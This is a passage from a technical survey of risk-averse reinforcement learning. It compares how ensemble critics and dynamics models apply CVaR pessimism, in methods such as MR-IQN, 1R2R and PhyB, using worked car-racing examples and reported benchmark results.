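2. It measures each critic's Wasserstein distance from the pool, which is the square root of the average squared difference between their quantiles. The largest distance becomes the radius.
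3. It takes the critic with the lowest CVaR as the reference.
4. It finds the lowest CVaR of any distribution that has mean μ and standard deviation σ and lies within the radius of the reference.

MR-IQN guards against missing data in two ways. It trains the policy to maximise this worst case, and it adds a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the one in the dataset.

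The search in step 4 has a closed-form answer. Let φ(u) be the weight that CVaR gives to each quantile, which is 1/α for u up to α and 0 above it. The worst distribution's quantiles are

h(u) = μ + σ × [λF⁻¹(u) − φ(u)], with the bracket rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1

where F⁻¹ is the reference critic's quantile function. The number λ is zero if the radius is wide enough and grows as it shrinks, which keeps h close to the reference. (The paper prints the term with F⁻¹ with the opposite sign. For returns, that would make the quantiles fall as u rises when λ is large.)

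When λ is zero, the worst CVaR is μ − √(1/α − 1) σ, the lower limit derived earlier, so under wide disagreement the objective becomes a standard-deviation penalty. Yoo and Woo found that following the objective's gradient often led to poor local optima, so they keep its value but replace the gradient of μ with the gradient of the most pessimistic critic's CVaR.

The fast line shows how strict this can be. The fifth critic has both the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation, so μ and σ are both 50. It is also the farthest from the pool, at a distance of about 63. At α = 0.1, the worst distribution in range gives −100 with probability 0.1 and about 67 otherwise. MR-IQN would score the line at −100, although no critic predicts a return below 0. At α = 0.5, which Yoo and Woo used in their main tests, the score is 0.

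The reported reduction in risk from MR-IQN is 11.2% to 18.5% compared with the best existing method. The 18.5% comes from simulated currency trading, where MR-IQN's average return over the worst half of outcomes was 557, compared with 454 for an otherwise identical algorithm without the model-risk objective. That percentage is the difference divided by MR-IQN's own score; dividing by the baseline's score gives an improvement of 23%. The 11.2% matches none of the comparisons in the main results.

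The trading result is also noisy, because MR-IQN's standard deviation over five runs was 173, larger than the difference of 103. The evidence is stronger for Wang's risk measure, which gives gradually more weight to worse outcomes instead of cutting off at α. With it, MR-IQN scored 1,640 ± 58 and the baseline 1,308 ± 90. In stock trading, where uncertainty was lower, the two algorithms performed almost equally at α = 0.5, and MR-IQN's mean return was lower, at 75 against 80. In a simulated drone flight through wind and obstacles, MR-IQN reached the goal in 88% of trials and collided in 12%, compared with 82% and 15% for the baseline.

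An ablation on the currency task tests the contributions of TQC, the model-risk objective and Fourier features, an input encoding that helps networks fit sharp changes. At α = 0.5, the version with none of them scored 154. TQC alone raised this to 476, and the model-risk objective alone raised it to 278. Removing either one from the full algorithm lowered the score by about 100 points, so the two seem to contribute about equally when the other components are present. No version maximised the pool's CVaR, so these tests don't show whether the worst-case search does better than pooling.

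### Offline methods that don't rely on disagreement

Two earlier offline algorithms, O-RAAC (Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) and CODAC (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021), apply CVaR to the learned return distribution but handle missing data in other ways. According to Yoo and Woo, O-RAAC only lets the policy make small changes to actions like those in the dataset, while CODAC builds on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's scores for actions that the dataset lacks.

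Both methods use CVaR to handle aleatoric uncertainty. If the learned distribution for an untried corner speed is a narrow peak at 100, its CVaR is also about 100, and only the constraint or the lowered scores can keep the agent away from that speed. Neither method needs several critics to disagree in the right places, but the strength of the constraint becomes critical. Yoo and Woo argue that O-RAAC stays too close to the dataset to improve on it and that CODAC is sensitive to its settings.

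Their drone results support this. At α = 0.5, O-RAAC reached the goal in 23% of trials and collided in 68%, while CODAC reached it in 65% and collided in 21%. On 12 standard locomotion datasets, O-RAAC scored an average of 32, CODAC 61 and MR-IQN 69. Developers of a competing method made these comparisons, and the locomotion score for MR-IQN uses Wang's measure, not CVaR.

### Averaging the CVaRs and filtering the actions

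*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of quantile critics to drive a simulated car through intersections without traffic lights. It does more than RACER to keep the critics different. Each of the five critics trains on a random 90% of the transitions and adds its output to that of a fixed random network, which preserves some disagreement where data are scarce.

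The Bellman target averages the critics' quantiles at each level, and the policy maximises their average CVaR at α = 0.25. As shown earlier, the CVaR of a quantile average equals the average CVaR, so both steps use the less cautious way of combining critics.

Li and colleagues use the critics' disagreement in a safety filter, which changes the policy's steering and acceleration as little as possible while keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles and the road's edges. They measure uncertainty by combining the standard deviation of the critics' CVaRs with the average variance within the critics' tails. The filter relaxes its constraint when uncertainty is below its 95th percentile and tightens it when uncertainty is higher, twice as steeply above the 97.5th percentile.

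The table compares the four algorithms with the fast line, using α = 0.5 for MR-IQN. All four score the slow line at 60.

| Algorithm | Critics' target | Policy maximises | Policy's score for the fast line |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQC | Pool without its highest atoms | Mean of means | 90 |
| RACER | Each critic's own distribution | Pooled CVaR at 0.1 | 0 |
| MR-IQN | Pool, as in TQC | Worst CVaR within the radius | 0 |
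| Li and colleagues | Quantile average | Average CVaR at 0.25 | 80 |

The policy of Li and colleagues would therefore choose the fast line and rely on the filter for any correction. This can work for collisions, because the filter measures distances directly. The filter offers less protection against a danger that appears only in the critics' predicted returns, such as a rollover on rough ground.

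In the main test, one version of the system completed 92.3% of trips and ended 4.5% in a collision or other violation. The best competing method completed 88.5% and had violations in 11.5%, but it was faster on average, at 8.7 metres per second against 7.3. In dense traffic, the system's violation rate was 7.9%, about half that of the safest competitor. These figures include the effect of the filter, so they don't measure how well averaging the CVaRs works on its own.

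### Worst cases over whole sets of scores

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) returns to critics that output a single number per action. Its algorithm, ERSAC, treats each critic's scores for all the actions in a state as one vector and builds a set around the critics' vectors. Both the Bellman target and the policy's objective use the lowest average score the policy could get from any vector in the set.

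The shape of the set determines how the critics' scores combine. A box takes the lowest score for each action separately, which reproduces SAC-N's minimum. A convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the critics' score vectors, gives the policy's average score under the most pessimistic critic. An ellipsoid gives the policy's mean score across critics minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

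Suppose one critic scores the fast line at 10 and the slow line at 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that picks each line half the time gets 5 from either critic, so the hull also gives 5. The box gives 0 because it combines each line's lowest score, and those scores come from different critics. If the policy always picks the same line, the box and the hull both give 0.

CVaR would fit into the same scheme. Limiting each critic's weight in the hull to 1/(αN) gives the CVaR, across the N critics, of the policy's average score. As α rises from 1/N to 1, the set shrinks from the full hull to the ordinary mean. Chenreddy and Delage test three sets, but not this one.

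The less strict sets helped most when data were scarce. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 1,000 transitions, the box scored 69, the hull 74 and the ellipsoid 97, on a scale where 100 is a reference policy's return. With 100,000 transitions, they scored 98, 100 and 104. But in a small machine-replacement problem with a medium-sized dataset, the box scored 97, slightly more than the others.

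Chenreddy and Delage also compared an ellipsoid large enough to contain every critic's vector with one that contained 90% of them. The smaller ellipsoid scored as well or up to 5 points better in each of six tests on small problems. They suggest that it avoids too much pessimism by excluding outlying critics. The differences are small, but they count against assuming that outlying critics should always get the extra weight that RACER's pooling can give them.

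## CVaR over an ensemble of dynamics models

A dynamics model predicts one step at a time, so an agent has to run a policy inside the model to score it. Each run, called a rollout, starts from a known state. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next state and reward. The discounted sum of the predicted rewards is one sample of the return. With an ensemble, the agent also has to choose which model predicts each step, and this choice can affect the policy's score more than α does.

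### Three ways to run a policy through an ensemble

The agent can average the models' predicted next states at every step, draw a new model at random for every step, or draw one model and keep it for the whole rollout.

Suppose a lap has 20 identical corners, each taking one step, and the car receives a penalty of 1 at each corner where it runs more than 1 metre wide. Nine of ten models predict that the car holds its line at every corner. The tenth predicts that it runs 2 metres wide at every corner and recovers before the next. Penalties are not discounted.

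If the agent averages the predicted states, the car runs 0.2 metres wide at each corner, which incurs no penalty. The danger disappears from both the mean and the tail. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) object to averaged models for this reason in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. When predictions form several peaks, their mean often lies between the peaks, where no model assigns high probability.

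If the agent redraws the model at every corner, it has a 10% chance of going wide at each one, independently of the others. The mean cost is 2. A cost of 5 or more has probability 0.043 and a cost of exactly 4 has probability 0.090, so the worst tenth of laps includes all those that cost 5 or more and some that cost 4. The return's CVaR at 0.1 is about −4.6.

If the agent keeps one model for the whole lap, the return is −20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean return is still −2, but the CVaR is −20.

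| Procedure | Mean return | CVaR of the return at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the predicted states | 0 | 0 |
| Redraw the model at every step | −2 | −4.6 |
| Keep one model for the lap | −2 | −20 |

Redrawing the model replaces one persistent error with independent errors, which even out over a lap. The effect grows with the length of the lap. Over 200 such corners, the CVaR is about −28 with redrawing and −200 when one model is kept throughout.

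Keeping one model for each lap pools the returns of whole laps, so the five summaries of an ensemble of critics apply unchanged. Redrawing the model at each step instead pools the models' predictions for that step, which is equivalent to running the policy in one environment whose transition probabilities are the average of the models' probabilities.

Keeping one model for the whole lap fits the agent's real situation better, because the physics doesn't change between corners. If the tenth model is right about the tyres at one corner, it is right about them at every corner. Redrawing can still be the more cautious choice, however. Suppose a lap has ten corners and each of ten models predicts that the car runs wide at one corner, a different one for each model. Keeping any one model then gives a return of −1, so the CVaR is −1. With redrawing, the car runs wide at several corners on some laps,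 and the CVaR is about −2.8.

The two means agree in these examples only because the car recovers after each corner. Suppose instead that the tenth model predicts a sideways drift of 10 centimetres at each of 20 steps, and the car leaves the road at 1.5 metres. An agent that keeps one model throughout has a 10% chance of leaving the road. If it redraws the model at every step, it has to draw the tenth model at least 15 times to leave the road, which has a probability of about one in 100 billion, so redrawing removes the crash from the mean too.

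Redrawing the model during a rollout remains common because small errors compound and make long rollouts unreliable. Many algorithms therefore simulate only a few steps from a state in the dataset and use a critic to estimate the rest of the return. (Short rollouts can leave the critic untrained on the states where they stop, which is called the edge-of-reach problem.) Keeping one model for a five-step rollout doesn't solve the dilution, because the critic learns from every model's transitions and mixes them in its estimate for the rest of the lap. Preserving one model's forecast for a whole lap requires either full-length rollouts or a separate critic for each model.

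### Early methods

The oldest way to be cautious about a set of models is to plan for the worst one, which Rigter (2022) calls the robust approach in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. It requires a set of plausible models but not their probabilities. It usually maximises the expected return in the worst model, so it guards against epistemic uncertainty but doesn't account for how much the return varies from run to run. It can also sacrifice performance in nearly every case to improve one that is very unlikely.

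CVaR over models is less strict. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2017) uses it to train policies for simulated robots whose physical parameters, such as mass and friction, are uncertain. In each round, the algorithm samples many sets of parameters, runs one full trajectory with each, ranks the trajectories by return, and updates the policy on only the worst fraction. Each trajectory uses one model throughout, so a persistent danger in that model affects the whole trajectory. For the lap with 20 corners, the worst tenth would consist almost entirely of trajectories from the tenth model. However, EPOpt's models come from a distribution that the designer specifies for a simulator, not from networks trained on the same data, so they can cover only the errors that the designer thought to include.

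In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) maximise a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of return over models. With equal weights, the lap scores (−2 − 20)/2 = −11. Unlike pure CVaR, this objective gives some credit for good performance in ordinary models. Lobo and colleagues optimised it with mixed-integer linear programming, but Lin and colleagues note that such methods don't scale to high-dimensional tasks.

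Two offline algorithms from the same year, MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) and MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues), change the rewards instead of taking a tail average. MOPO subtracts a multiple of the largest standard deviation that any member predicts from each predicted reward. This penalty can be small even when the members' mean predictions differ widely. MOReL ends the rollout with a large negative reward when the largest difference between the members' predicted states exceeds a threshold.

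Penalties of this kind act at every step, so redrawing doesn't dilute them. With a threshold of 1 metre, MOReL would end the example lap at the first corner. But these penalties, like the standard-deviation penalty on critics, treat good and bad surprises alike. MOReL would also stop the car if the tenth model predicted a position 2 metres further along the track.

### Perturbing the transitions in 1R2R

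Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, combine redrawn models with CVaR at every step. Their offline algorithm, 1R2R, trains seven networks on the dataset and keeps the five with the lowest error on held-out transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm then generates practice data as follows:

1. It starts from a state in the dataset and takes the current policy's action.
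2. It draws ten candidate next states, choosing one of the five models at random for each.
3. It scores every candidate with the critic.
4. It changes the candidates' probabilities in the way that lowers the expected score most, under the limit that no probability may grow by a factor of more than 1/α.
5. It draws the next state from the changed probabilities, stores the transition and continues from there, for one or five steps in total.

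The fourth step is the adversary's version of CVaR. With ten candidates and α = 0.5, the five with the lowest scores get a probability of 1/5 each and the others get none. With α = 0.9, the algorithm discards only the best candidate.

SAC then trains on batches that are half real data and half simulated data. The critic outputs a single number, and its update has no risk term. It learns pessimistic values because the simulated transitions are already biased towards bad outcomes.

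Rigter and colleagues use the same mechanism for both kinds of uncertainty. A low-scoring candidate can appear because one model disagrees with the rest, or because every model predicts a wide spread of outcomes. The reweighting is the same in either case. They prove this for a simplified case with one-dimensional states. Let each model's prediction be normal with standard deviation σ_A, let the models' means be normal with standard deviation σ_E, and let the value of the next state change by K per unit of state. The CVaR of the next state's value is then

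V(μ₀) − c |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where V(μ₀) is the value at the average prediction and c = φ(z)/α, the multiple found earlier for a normal distribution. This is the pooled CVaR, applied to one step. For example, take σ_A = 3, σ_E = 4 and K = 1. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.80 × 5 = 4.0. Unlimited data would remove σ_E and reduce the penalty to 2.4, which reflects the environment's own randomness.

The factor K distinguishes this penalty from those in MOPO and MOReL. If the models disagree about something that doesn't affect the return, K is zero and so is the penalty.

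A one-step example in the paper shows both effects. The reward equals the next state, and the data cover only some actions. An agent that maximises the ordinary value chooses an action outside the data, where the ensemble extrapolates upwards. Among the actions in the data, 0.4 has the highest mean reward, but its outcomes vary widely. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 instead chooses −0.35, which the data cover well and whose outcomes vary less.

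1R2R applies CVaR at each step (nested CVaR) rather than once to the total return (static CVaR), so a mild α can add up to strong caution over many steps. Rigter and colleagues tried only α = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which would still not protect the car with 20 corners. At each corner, the adversary can raise the 10% chance of running wide to 0.1/α, so the lap scores −4 at α = 0.5 and −2.2 at α = 0.9. α would have to be 0.1 at every step to reach the −20 that results from keeping one model for the whole lap.

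### How 1R2R performed

On 12 standard locomotion datasets, 1R2R did better than most of the methods compared and about as well as the strongest ones that ignore risk. The physics in these environments is deterministic, so any benefit from pessimism here comes from avoiding the models' errors.

Rigter and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the algorithm. When the data came from random actions, replacing risk-averse sampling with ordinary sampling made the critic's values diverge for Hopper and Walker2D, a one-legged and a two-legged robot. Replacing the ensemble with a single model also made them diverge. When the data came from the training history of a mediocre policy, removing the risk-averse sampling lowered Hopper's score from 93 to 55. Removing it made no clear difference on a mixture of mediocre and expert data, where Hopper scored 82 with it and 89 without it, well within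 the variation between runs. With a single model, Hopper scored only 46 on that mixture.

The stochastic tests measured the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. In one test, the agent must convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. Waiting can bring a better rate, but the rate may also fall and not recover.

| Currency exchange | Worst tenth | Average |
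|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 |
| 1R2R without risk-averse sampling | 31.4 | 99.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 |

Risk-averse sampling doubled the worst-tenth score but reduced the average by about a fifth. A single model did nearly as well as the ensemble, so the gain in this task comes from aversion to aleatoric uncertainty. CODAC, which uses no dynamics model, scored slightly higher in the tail.

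In a simulated HIV treatment task, 1R2R scored 53.9 in the worst tenth and CODAC scored 26.7. But RAMBO, which trains its dynamics model adversarially and isn't designed to avoid aleatoric risk, scored 52.5. So a method can do well in the worst tenth simply by learning a better policy.

Rigter and colleagues also added random horizontal forces, like gusts of wind, to Hopper and Walker2D. The table shows the worst-tenth scores averaged over the two robots and two wind strengths. TD3+BC is TD3 with an extra term that keeps the policy close to the dataset.

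| Source of the data | 1R2R with CVaR | CODAC | RAMBO | Conservative Q-learning | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 31 | 32 | 26 | 37 | 35 |
| Training history of a mediocre policy | 43 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 37 | 37 | 26 | 59 | 58 |

According to the paper, 1R2R with CVaR performed best on data from the mediocre policy and on training histories. For the mediocre policy, this is true only in that 1R2R came within 10% of the best score on three of the four tasks. It had the top score on none of them, and its average was below those of three other methods. Its clear success was on training histories, which contain a wide range of behaviour. It fell far behind on the mixture of mediocre and expert data. Rigter and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that model-based methods struggle with datasets of several distinct behaviours.

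The paper also claims that risk aversion alone keeps the policy from drifting away from the data, but one of its own tests weakens that claim. When the agent trained only on simulated transitions, its scores fell on all six Walker2D tasks tested, in one case from 46 to 2. The real transitions that make up half of each training batch therefore seem essential. Using 15 models instead of 5, or 50 candidates instead of 10, mostly gave similar or lower scores, so approximating the tail better didn't help.

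The developers chose α and the rollout length for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which a team with only a fixed dataset couldn't do. They tuned most of the competing methods the same way. They also note that each model predicts a normal distribution, which can't represent a next state with two separate possibilities, such as a wheel that either grips or slips. And because 1R2R treats all uncertainty alike, if the ensemble underestimates the uncertainty that comes from limited data, a user can't correct for this without also increasing the aversion to ordinary randomness. They suggest the composite risk measures of Eriksson and colleagues as a remedy.

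### Weighting the worst models in PhyB

PhyB, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, keeps a large pool of models and draws N of them in each round of training. For a given state and action, it calculates the expected value of the next step under each model and selects the k lowest values. The main comparisons use N = 10 and k = 5. The five models that give the lowest values can differ from one state and action to another.

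PhyB's target uses a weighted average of the selected models' values. The weight of a model with value q is proportional to exp(−q/λ), so lower values count for more. The average approaches the minimum as λ shrinks towards zero, and as λ grows, the weights become equal and it approaches the CVaR at k/N = 0.5 of the ten values.

PhyB can be far more pessimistic than an equally weighted average of the worst half of the models. For the lap with 20 corners, the worst five models at each corner are the tenth model, whose value is 1 lower than the rest, and four others. Equal weights lower the value by 0.2 per corner, for a total of −4. With λ = 0.33, the paper's standard setting, the tenth model gets a weight of 0.84 and the lap scores −16.8.

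Exponential weighting also lacks two of CVaR's coherence properties. First, the result does not scale in proportion to the rewards, because multiplying every value by ten shifts weight towards the worst model. Second, raising one model's value can lower the result. With λ = 0.33, the values 9 and 10 combine to 9.05, but 9 and 11 combine to 9.00, because the higher value loses nearly all its weight. The proofs by Lin and colleagues rule out this decrease by requiring λ to be at least the widest gap between the models' values.

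The proof that repeated Bellman updates converge needs a stronger condition. With γ = 0.99, λ must be at least about 50 times the widest gap between the models' values, so at λ = 0.33 those values could differ by no more than 0.007 anywhere. The algorithm may well converge without meeting this condition, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 locomotion datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the best competitor. PMDB concentrates its weight around one low quantile of the models instead of spreading it over several. PhyB also limits how far each update can move the policy, so the weights don't account for the whole score.

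To test the weights, Lin and colleagues replaced the weighted combination with one model from the worst five. The score fell on all 12 datasets tested, and the average dropped from 103 to 92. This is good evidence for combining several pessimistic models, but not for preferring exponential weights to equal ones, because no test used equal weights. Raising λ to 1, which makes the weights more equal, improved nine of the 12 scores and changed the average by less than 1%.

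They also varied N and k on three datasets that mix mediocre and expert data.

| Models drawn (N) | Models kept (k) | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 116.5 | 112.4 | 109.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |

The highest scores come from N = k = 5, where the algorithm discards no model and all the pessimism comes from the weights. Lin and colleagues say these results agree with their theorem that a larger N or smaller k lowers the estimated value. But the table reports actual returns, which a pessimistic estimate is supposed to improve. On this data, selecting the worst half of the models slightly lowered returns. The result might have been different on poor data, where the models can make larger errors.

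PhyB also scored 101.6 on the currency task, where the paper lists 1R2R at 78.8. The lower score is 1R2R's average return after its developers had tuned it for the worst tenth of outcomes. TD3+BC averaged 100.4, and 1R2R without its risk-averse sampling averaged 99.7. PhyB's score shows that it earns a good average return in a noisy environment, but does not measure its worst outcomes.

### Caution that fades as data accumulate

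Five or ten neural networks are a rough stand-in for the agent's uncertainty about the environment. In a problem with few states, the agent can calculate a posterior distribution instead, which gives the probability of every possible model in light of the data. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, build CVaR into the Bellman equation in this way:

V(s) = CVaR_α over models of { r + γ E[V(s′)] }

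Inside the braces, E averages over the next states that one model predicts, and CVaR then takes the lower tail of these means across models. Each step uses a fresh draw from the posterior. The agent is therefore averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. If a car's risk of rolling over were known precisely to be 5%, the agent would include that risk in the expected return but add no further penalty. 1R2R would add a penalty however many laps the car had driven.

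Wang and Zhou prove that, for large datasets, the pessimism penalty at each step is about γc times the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by √n, where n is the number of records of that state and action. Suppose the standard deviation is 10, n is 100, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, which makes c about 1.755. The penalty is then 0.99 × 1.755 × 10/√100, or about 1.7. If every state were like this one, the discounted penalties would add up to about 174. With 10,000 records per state and action, the total would be about 17.

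The estimate also has random error from the data, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound. At a single step, it exceeds the true value about 4% of the time with α = 0.1 and 21% of the time with α = 0.5. The theorem assumes that the number of records of each action the policy takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so it doesn't cover actions missing from the data, where an offline agent most needs help.

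Wang and Zhou designed the method for an agent that keeps collecting data. Before each episode, the agent draws several models from the posterior and plans with the CVaR across them. The random draw allows some exploration. In their theoretical analysis, the number of draws is 1/α, rounded up, so an agent with α = 0.1 plans with the worst of ten sampled models.

### Hazards that are missing from the estimate

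All these methods reweight outcomes that a model already predicts. If the estimated probability of a crash is zero, multiplying it by 1/α leaves it at zero, however small α is. The methods therefore don't protect an agent that relies on one estimated distribution from a hazard that hasn't yet appeared in its data.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with credal sets, sets of probability distributions consistent with the evidence. The method needs one trained network instead of an ensemble. It counts the training examples that resemble the current case, giving closer ones more weight, and keeps every distribution that fits them nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The set is larger when there are fewer similar examples. The agent chooses the prediction with the lowest tail loss under the least favourable distribution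 in the set.

Suppose a clean run through a corner returns 20, a crash returns −50, and the data contain n runs with no crashes. Let the set include every crash probability that gives n crash-free runs at least a 5% chance. The highest such probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Crash-free runs | Estimated crash probability | Highest probability in the set | CVaR at 0.1 from the estimate | Lowest CVaR at 0.1 in the set |
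|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% | 20 | −50 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% | 20 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 20 | 17.9 |

With the set, the agent starts out very cautious and becomes less so as safe runs accumulate, whereas with the point estimate it drives the corner as confidently after 10 runs as after 1,000. Löhr and colleagues report that their method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions in both reinforcement learning and classification, with little loss of expected performance.

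## Where in the learning loop the pessimism is applied

A pessimistic rule in the Bellman target compounds across steps, because each target already contains the pessimistic estimate for the next step. If the rule is used only in the policy's score, it applies once, to the whole remaining return. The same CVaR level α can therefore give very different values in the two cases, and sometimes different actions.

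### Static and nested CVaR

Suppose a car takes two corners per lap, with an independent 10% chance of a penalty of 1 at each. Static CVaR is computed on the total return of a lap. The car gets both penalties with probability 0.01 and exactly one with probability 0.18, so the worst tenth of laps contains all the double penalties and some of the single ones. At α = 0.1, static CVaR is (0.01 × −2 + 0.09 × −1)/0.1 = −1.1.

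Nested CVaR works backwards from the last corner. The worst tenth of outcomes there all incur the penalty, so the corner is worth −1. Adding this to the first corner's return and taking the worst tenth again gives −2, the same value as if a return of −2 were certain, although it happens on only one lap in a hundred.

| Corners | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.1 | Nested CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
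| 2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2 |
| 10 | −1 | −2.8 | −10 |
| 100 | −10 | −15.5 | −100 |

The gap between static and nested CVaR widens with the number of corners because independent penalties partly even out over a lap, and only static CVaR accounts for this. Over n corners, static CVaR is roughly 0.53√n below the mean for large n, while nested CVaR is 0.9n below it. Discounting limits how far both can fall below the mean. If each step adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the distance approaches cσ/√(1 − γ²) for static CVaR and cσ/(1 − γ) for nested CVaR, where c is the number of standard deviations by which a normal distribution's CVaR falls below its mean. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these limits are about 7cσ and 100cσ.

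*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities by chosen factors. For static CVaR, the product of these factors along a trajectory may not exceed 1/α. An adversary who uses the whole factor of 10 to make the first penalty certain can't make the second more likely, so the second corner keeps its ordinary mean of −0.1 and the total is −1.1. For nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new factor of 10 at every corner.

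A developer could compensate with a milder α at each step, but the right value depends on the horizon. To match static CVaR at 0.1 in this example, nested CVaR needs α = 0.18 for two corners and about 0.65 for a hundred. This is one possible explanation for 1R2R's mild values of α. The right value also depends on how the risks at different corners are related. If a slippery track means that the car gets either every penalty or none, and the first corner reveals which, static and nested CVaR are equal at the same α.

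When the steps are independent, nested CVaR is the sum of the separate CVaRs, and static CVaR is at least as high by the fourth coherence property. Static CVaR can be lower than nested CVaR if the steps are dependent.

### Plans that stop looking best

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best once part of it has happened. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a decision problem, retold here with a car. The weather is wet or dry with equal probability. In dry weather, the run returns 10. In wet weather, driving slowly returns 0, while driving fast returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

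With α = 0.7, the plan to drive slowly in the wet has a CVaR of 2.9 before the weather is known, and the plan to drive fast has a CVaR of −7.1, so the slow plan is better. If it then rains and the car applies CVaR at 0.7 again to the remaining outcomes, driving slowly is worth 0 and driving fast is worth 14.3, so the car switches to driving fast. The choice changes because the runs in which fast driving pays off are the best 30% of all possible runs before the weather is known, and CVaR at 0.7 leaves those out. Once the track is wet, they make up 60% of the remaining outcomes, and CVaR includes half of them.

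Nested CVaR never leads to this kind of change of plan, because it is calculated on the assumption that the car will apply the same rule after the rain starts. But under nested CVaR, the plan is to drive fast from the outset. That plan's nested CVaR is 11.2, far above its static CVaR of −7.1, so putting CVaR in every target is not always the more cautious choice.

The best policy for static CVaR may also depend on rewards that the car has already received. Suppose that early in a lap the car has a 5% chance of a penalty of 100, which leaves it undamaged. At the last corner, driving slowly returns 10 and driving fast returns 0 or 40 with equal chance. At α = 0.1, always driving slowly and always driving fast both give a CVaR of −40, but driving fast after a penalty and slowly otherwise gives −35. A penalised lap is always among the worst tenth, so driving fast is better there because it returns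 20 on average rather than 10. On other laps, a return of 0 would be in the worst tenth, so the certain return of 10 is better.

A policy based only on the car's position and speed can't make this distinction. Neither can an agent that reapplies CVaR to the remaining return in each state, as RACER does when it trains its policy. Such an agent would always drive slowly at the last corner. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that risk-sensitive methods based on learned return distributions can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

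The −35 policy drives less carefully after a bad start. This is reasonable if the developer cares only about the lap's total, but worrying if each further accident does new harm.

### Keeping track of a target

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can optimise static CVaR if its state includes a running account of its rewards. Their method applies the maximisation formula for CVaR to the total return, treating the variable a as a target. For a fixed a, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below a. This shortfall is an ordinary expectation, so Bellman's recursion works again if the agent keeps track of the remaining target, which becomes (a − r)/γ after a reward r. The agent solves the problem for every starting target a and chooses the one with the highest value of a − (expected shortfall)/α.

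In the last-corner example, without discounting, the best starting target is 10. After a penalty of 100, the car must still earn 110 to reach the target. Driving slowly leaves a shortfall of 100, while driving fast leaves a shortfall of either 110 or 70, which averages 90. The car therefore drives fast. On other laps it needs only 10, so it drives slowly, which earns 10 for certain. The average shortfall over all laps is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, which gives 10 − 4.5/0.1 = −35, as before.

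The drawback is that the target can be any real number, so even a problem with a few physical states becomes one with infinitely many states.

### Keeping track of the risk level

Chow and colleagues proposed an extra state variable that always lies between 0 and 1: the risk level that still applies. They started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy whose next state s′ has probability p(s′), and with Z the return still to come,

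CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_αξ(s′)(Z given s′)

where each factor ξ(s′) is between 0 and 1/α and the changed probabilities p(s′)ξ(s′) sum to 1. If the adversary makes a state three times as likely, the level there rises from α to 3α, so less pessimism remains to be applied afterwards. This is the identity behind Tselishchev's lemma for pooled ensembles, with next states in place of members.

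To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues chose the best action at every state and risk level inside this recursion. They interpolated between a limited number of risk levels and reported that one run gave the optimal policy for every starting α. They demonstrated the method on path planning over a large grid. Several later papers built on it, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles.

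Hau and colleagues proved that the method can return the wrong value however finely it divides the risk levels. The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, but choosing actions inside the minimisation introduces an error. In the real problem, the agent commits to a plan and the adversary then finds the worst probabilities for it, whereas the recursion lets the agent choose after seeing what the adversary has done.

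In the weather problem at α = 0.5, the adversary can set the probability w of wet weather to anything from 0 to 1. The table lists what each plan is worth for several values of w.

| Probability of wet weather, w | Slow in the wet | Fast in the wet | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

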